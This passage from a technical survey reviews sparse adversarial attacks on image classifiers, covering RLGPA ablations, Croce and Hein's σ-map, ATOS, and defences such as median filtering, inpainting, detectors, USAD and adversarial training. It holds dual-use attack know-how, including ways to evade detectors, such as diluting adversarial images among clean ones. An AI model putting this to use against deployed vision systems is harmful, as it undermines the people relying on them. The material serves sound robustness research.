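| Planner without memory ordering | 30.0 | 79.4 | 51% |
| Planner with smallest-first only | 173.0 | 235.3 | 36% |
| Planner with largest-first only | 301.0 | 344.0 | 3% |
| Groups never rebuilt | 128.0 | 336.6 | 21% |
| Planner receives no information about the attack's state | 44.5 | 82.0 | 44% |
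| Planner reset for each image | 122.5 | 112.3 | 21% |

Regrouping and memory ordering account for most of the attack's performance. The full planner does about as well as an attack that always uses memory ordering with medium groups (p = 0.85 for the difference), and it is not significantly better than the fixed schedule (p = 0.11). It beats a random choice among the seven options, which succeeded on 46% of images, but it reduces the mean number of changed values only from 38.0 to 35.6.

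Learning the group size did not significantly improve on always using medium groups. The elaborate reward also made no clear difference compared with a simpler one, the number of dimensions restored per query, which gave a median of 24.0. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both results and describe the choice of ordering as the planner's main contribution.

The poor result with a planner reset for each image needs careful interpretation because that planner barely trained. The planner starts training only after it has stored 128 rounds, and the training counts imply about 80 rounds per image. The reset planner made only 107 training updates over all 100 images, compared with 7,936 for the planner that kept its experience. Its results are identical to those of a planner with training switched off.

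An untrained planner is also worse than a random choice, because its initial weights can make it arbitrarily favour one option. Five untrained planners had an average median of 217.5 changed values, although the best reached 29.0 by luck. The fall from 122.5 to 24.5 shows that training corrects an arbitrary preference, but not that the attack needs a trained planner, since memory ordering alone reaches 25.5 without training. An attacker with a single image would do better to use memory ordering.

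The planner learns something that carries over to new images. Zhou and colleagues trained it on up to 120 images and, at several points, froze it and tested it on the same 20 other images. The median number of changed values fell from 165 before training to 41.5 after 20 training images and 23 after 40, then stayed close to 23. After 40 training images, all 20 test images had improved. A trained planner's performance also depends on the information about the attack's progress. Shuffling the states so that the planner received the wrong ones raised the median from 24.5 to about 33.

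The best group size depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, medium groups of 1% gave a slightly lower median than the standard 0.2% (23.0 compared with 24.5), but the difference was not significant. In targeted attacks on the ImageNet ResNet, the attack with 1% groups never reduced the share of changed values below about 2%, while with 0.2% groups it reached 0.5% after about 11,500 queries. With 0.1% groups, this took about 14,500 queries, and the final result was nearly the same.

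### Changes that keep their size

RLGPA decides only whether each dimension returns to its original value. A dimension that stays changed keeps the value it had in the starting image, even if a much smaller change would be enough. In the linear example, the two changes left by smallest-first ordering lower the score by 5.2, although 5.0 would be enough. Shrinking them until the image reaches the decision boundary would reduce the L2 norm from 1.20 to 1.16.

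Zhou and colleagues report no L2 norms, so how RLGPA trades off L0 against L2 is unknown. For targeted attacks that start from another photograph, the rough calculation used earlier for SparseEvo puts the L2 norms of the median perturbations at about 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on ImageNet, well above the usual limits. The true norms could be higher, because restoring the smallest changes first tends to leave the largest in place.

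The 2026 paper cites the unimportance-matrix attack but does not test it. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that this attack had a median L2 norm of 0.28 in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and changed about 2,800 of the 3,072 values in an image. RLGPA changes about 26 values and uses a quarter of the queries, but its L2 norm is probably much larger, and it was tested on a different network.

Combining RLGPA with Sign-OPT would be easy, since RLGPA can start from any adversarial image. Starting from Sign-OPT's dense perturbation would keep the L2 norm at or below Sign-OPT's, but would leave little room to restore dimensions. Zhou and colleagues did not test this combination.

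## Whether sparse, small changes are harder to see or to defend against

Researchers keep both norms small mainly because they expect people to overlook changes that are few and slight, and expect such changes to survive defences better than dense ones. The evidence on visibility consists largely of example pictures. Results against defences vary with the defence, and most are for sparse changes of unlimited size.

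### The σ-map

A slight shift in colour is easy to spot in a clear sky and hard to spot in grass. Croce and Hein therefore argue that one cap for the whole image must be very low to hide every change. Their σ-map gives each colour value its own limit, based on how much the image varies around it:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the value and its two horizontal neighbours, then do the same with its two vertical neighbours.
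2. Take the square root of the smaller result. This is σᵢⱼ for pixel i and colour channel j.
3. Allow only new values of the form (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ, where λᵢ lies between −κ and κ and the result lies between 0 and 1.

Using the smaller deviation prevents changes to pixels on edges that run parallel to the sides of the image. Along a vertical edge, the values change from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the vertical deviation is zero and the pixel can't change. Croce and Hein show that altered pixels on such an edge stand out even when they are similar in colour to some of their neighbours.

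All three channels of a pixel share one λᵢ, so the attack mostly brightens or darkens the pixel instead of giving it a new colour. In greyscale images, the attack adds λᵢσᵢ to the original value.

Suppose a colour value is 0.50, its horizontal neighbours are 0.40 and 0.60, and its vertical neighbours are 0.45 and 0.55. The standard deviation is 0.082 horizontally and 0.041 vertically, and σ is the square root of the smaller one, about 0.20. With κ = 0.4, which Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, the value can change by at most 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.04, or about ten of the 256 brightness levels.

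Croce and Hein also tried two attacks that changed 2.7% of the pixels in the photograph where the unrestricted attack's changes to 0.04% are plainly visible. The altered pixels were still visible with a uniform cap on each change, but not with the σ-map, even though that attack changed almost 70 times as many pixels as the unrestricted one. Croce and Hein judged the pictures themselves rather than testing them with observers.

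### What the σ-map costs the attacker

Croce and Hein report a success rate of 50–70% for these attacks on ordinary networks. That range matches the results for σ-PGD, which is PGD0 with the σ-map's limits. It reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88.4% to 27.6% by changing up to 100 pixels, so it succeeded on about 69% of the images the network had classified correctly. On MNIST, with up to 50 pixels, it succeeded on about 50%.

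However, the pictures that compare the kinds of attack come from σ-CornerSearch, the σ-map version of CornerSearch. By the same calculation, σ-CornerSearch succeeded on about 41% of CIFAR-10 images and 19% of MNIST images. Without the σ-map, CornerSearch needed only ten pixels to reduce the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.2%.

σ-PGD succeeds more often, but its changes are easier to see. It uses every pixel it may change, and it sometimes brightens one pixel while darkening its neighbour. Lowering κ makes the changes less visible but also makes the attack fail more often. The 50–70% range is therefore too high for changes as inconspicuous as those in the main pictures.

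### ATOS and measures of visibility

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, present ATOS, a white-box attack that penalises both the number of changed groups and the size of the largest changes. A group can be a single value, a pixel's three channels or a patch of neighbouring pixels. Each group adds

1 − exp(−s/(2σ²))

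to the penalty, where s is the sum of the squared changes in the group and σ is a small constant unrelated to the σ-map. Like σ-zero's smooth count, this approximates the number of changes, but it counts groups instead of single values.

When groups overlap, this penalty favours changes that lie close together. Suppose each group contains three consecutive values in a long row and starts one value after the previous group. Away from the ends of the row, two adjacent changes affect four groups, while two distant changes affect six.

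ATOS limits the size of the changes using a smooth approximation to the gradient of the L∞ norm. This approximation pulls each change δᵢ towards zero with a strength proportional to exp(p|δᵢ|), where p is a constant. With p = 20 and two changes of 0.5 and 0.3, the larger one receives 98% of the pull. The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose a cap for each image.

Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but this figure does not measure visibility. The size penalty also ignores where a change falls, so it penalizes a change in a clear sky as much as an equal change in grass. Croce and Hein's objection to uniform caps also applies to this penalty. ATOS does not aim only for invisibility, because visible changes to a robust network's input can show which features would lead to a different predicted class.

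Some papers measure visibility with a formula such as SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows and averages the results. A score of 1 means the images are identical. Williams and Li use SSIM for SA-MOO, but the average can be high even when a few pixels are conspicuous. With windows of 11 × 11 pixels, 20 isolated changes in an ImageNet image affect only about 5% of the windows. Even if the similarity fell to zero in all of them, the average would be about 0.95. Such a score cannot replace asking people whether they notice the changes.

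### Filtering out isolated changes

Sparse perturbations are vulnerable to image processing when their changes are large and isolated. A median filter replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood. If one pixel in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of values near 0.5 rises to 1.0, it cannot be the median, so the filter removes it. The filter does not remove a change that raises the whole neighbourhood by 0.02, because the median also rises by 0.02.

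*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents a defence based on the observation that L0 attacks tend to change scattered pixels by large amounts. In 100 CIFAR-10 images attacked with the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, about 90% of the altered pixels ended up with an extremely low or high value.

Their defence marks values below a threshold α or above a threshold β. It ignores high values in pixels that are bright in all three channels, since these often belong to the sky, and it ignores connected areas above a certain size. It then fills in the marked values from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting.

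The table shows how often each kind of processing restored the correct label on 1,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images per attack. The two attacks targeted different networks.

| Processing | Carlini–Wagner L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that keeps only the main patterns, best setting | 44.5% | 27.4% |
| Rounding to 8 brightness levels | 56.6% | 27.1% |
| Median filter | 79.8% | 85.3% |
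| Inpainting, α = 0.1 and β = 0.7 | 87.3% | 88.8% |

With thresholds tuned to JSMA, inpainting restored 96.1% of the images altered by that attack. The defence also reduced one network's accuracy on ordinary images from 100% to 95.6%.

L0 perturbations therefore survive some defences better than others. Rounding to eight levels moves a value by at most about 0.07, so it cannot undo a change of 0.5. A perturbation that is both sparse and small could be vulnerable to both rounding, which can erase small changes, and median filtering, which can erase isolated ones. But small changes would rarely create the extreme values that the inpainting defence detects. Grouped changes, such as those from ATOS, could also escape this defence by forming areas too large for it to mark. Zuo and colleagues did not test perturbations that are both sparse and small, or grouped ones.

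### Detecting sparse perturbations

A defender can also look for adversarial images and reject them. Zuo and colleagues trained a detector that passes an image and its inpainted copy through two identical networks and compares the outputs. On CIFAR-10, it detected 98.4% of the Carlini–Wagner L0 images and 99.5% of the JSMA images, and it wrongly flagged 2.0% of ordinary images. Feature squeezing, the method of Xu, Evans and Qi, compares a classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. It detected 98.1% of the Carlini–Wagner L0 images and 83.7% of the JSMA images, and it wrongly flagged 4.9% of ordinary images.

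The detector works even when the repair is poor. When Zuo and colleagues replaced inpainting with rounding, which restores few labels, the detector still caught more than 99% of the images from each attack. A detector trained only on JSMA images also caught 99.4% of Carlini–Wagner images.

Zuo and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attack inpainted its image at each step and, if the wrong label disappeared, tried again up to ten times. It evaded detection on 7 of 100 images. In another test, it kept the share of altered pixels with extreme values below 80% in only 5% of cases. They conclude that it is hard for attackers to control the size of the changes while minimising their number.

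That conclusion is too broad, because their attacker repeated the search without penalizing large changes. GreedyFool's capped version later limited the size of changes directly and still changed few pixels. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with a modified loss might evade their detector, and they call the balance between the number and size of changes critical for future attacks.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test batches of images instead of single ones. They compare a batch of queries with a set of clean images, using the features a classifier computes just before its final layer. One statistic measures how widely the features spread across the batch, and another measures how much each image's features vary when the defender adds random noise. USAD combines the two, and a statistical test keeps the false-alarm rate near 5%.

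On CIFAR-10, USAD detected essentially every batch of Sparse-PGD images, whether the attack changed 10 or 100 pixels per image. It did almost as well on attacks limited by the L1 norm, with a slight drop at the tightest limit of 10. Detection with the noise statistic alone depended much more on the size of the perturbation. It caught 23.1% of batches at an L1 limit of 10 and 71.9% at a limit of 30, but it caught every Sparse-PGD batch when the attack changed 50 or 100 pixels.

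None of these tests limits both the number and the size of the changes. Sparse-PGD could change its chosen pixels by any valid amount, and an L1 limit allows many tiny changes as well as a few large ones. Results for dense attacks suggest that small changes would be harder to detect. USAD detected 66.3% of batches from PGD when no value could change by more than 1/255, and all of them when the limit was 3/255. The comparison is not exact, because an attack limited to 1/255 may also fail to change many labels.

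An attacker could also hide adversarial images among clean ones. In batches of 50 images, USAD's detection rate for dense PGD at 4/255 fell from 100% to 35.0% when four fifths of the images were clean.

### Adversarial training under different norms

Adversarial training can make a network resist sparse perturbations, but how well it works depends heavily on the attack used in training. Croce and Hein trained networks against L∞, L2, L0 and σ-map perturbations, then attacked 500 images. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four L0 attacks they tried, and under either of their σ-map attacks. The pixel limits are the maximum number of pixels an attack could change.

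| Training | MNIST, L0, 15 pixels | MNIST, σ-map, 50 pixels | CIFAR-10, L0, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, σ-map, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6% | 49.2% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Against L∞ | 0.0% | 88.2% | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| Against L2 | 34.0% | 80.2% | 13.8% | 53.2% |
| Against L0 | 39.8% | 57.8% | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| Against the σ-map | 9.4% | 93.6% | 5.6% | 62.8% |

Training against large sparse changes gave little protection from small ones, and vice versa. Networks trained against dense L2 or L∞ perturbations resisted the σ-map attacks better than those trained against L0 perturbations. Training against dense perturbations therefore gives some protection from sparse, small ones.

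The size of the changes helps explain this. If a σ-map attack changes all three channels of 100 pixels by 0.04 each, the L2 norm is 0.04 × √300 ≈ 0.69, not far above the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. Turning one black pixel white far exceeds 0.5, so training with that limit never includes such a change.

Robustness under one norm can conflict with robustness under another. Consider two linear classifiers with weights (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), each with an original score of 5. They are equally robust under the L2 norm, because the smallest perturbation that brings either score to zero has a norm of 1. Under the L∞ norm, reaching zero takes a change of 1 for the first classifier but only 0.5 in each dimension for the second. If no value can change by more than 1, an attacker needs to change one dimension to defeat the first classifier and two to defeat the second. Concentrating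 the weights therefore helps against L∞ attacks but hurts against L0 attacks. This is consistent with the results for the MNIST network trained against L∞, which resisted σ-map attacks well but failed on every image under CornerSearch.

Weak attacks can hide such failures. The same MNIST network kept 96.0% accuracy under SparseFool.

### Stronger training against L0 attacks

Zhong and Liu used Sparse-PGD to generate the training examples, with 20 iterations per batch. They tested the networks with Sparse-AutoAttack, their suite of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS attacks, which counts an image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with at most 20 changed pixels.

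| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞, four networks | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against L2, four networks | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against L1, two networks | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against L0 with PGD0, two networks | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Against L0 with Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Against L0 with Sparse-PGD and TRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

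TRADES is a training method that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable predictions on perturbed ones. Zhong and Liu suggest that L1 training helps more than L2 or L∞ training because L1 attacks produce relatively sparse perturbations.

The networks trained with PGD0 kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but almost none under the full suite, so they had learned to resist one search method rather than sparse perturbations in general. The Sparse-PGD networks have a milder version of this problem. Without TRADES, accuracy was about 75% under either version of Sparse-PGD, but the score-based Sparse-RS reduced it to 36.2%. Zhong and Liu attribute the gap to gradient masking, where a network's gradients lead an attack away from perturbations that would work.

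The training also carries over only partly to other arrangements of pixels. The TRADES network kept 61.7% accuracy when an attacker could change 20 scattered pixels, but only 26.7% when the attacker could change one 5 × 5 patch. A network trained on such patches kept 55.9% against the patch attack.

Generating the examples takes a lot of computation, and attacks that use less can make the training fail. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that training with one Sparse-PGD step instead of 20 reduced accuracy under attack from 36.2% to 0.0% without TRADES, and from 61.7% to 31.0% with it. One of the networks trained without TRADES classified 77.5% of ordinary images correctly but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, because it had adapted to that attack's particular changes.

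They then scaled the one-step changes down to test whether only their size was wrong. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, although the full suite of attacks reduced it to zero. The one-step attack was therefore changing the wrong pixels, so training methods that adjust only the size of the changes could not fix the problem.

L0 training is also unstable because a small update to the network can completely change which pixels are best to attack. Two perturbations of 20 pixels each can be up to √120 ≈ 11 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with at most 1 for two perturbations within an L2 limit of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how abruptly the training gradient can change, and the bound grows with this distance. To smooth the loss, they combine a TRADES-style objective with soft labels, which give some probability to other classes. They report that this prevents the network from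 overfitting to the one-step attack and greatly narrows the gap with 20-step training.
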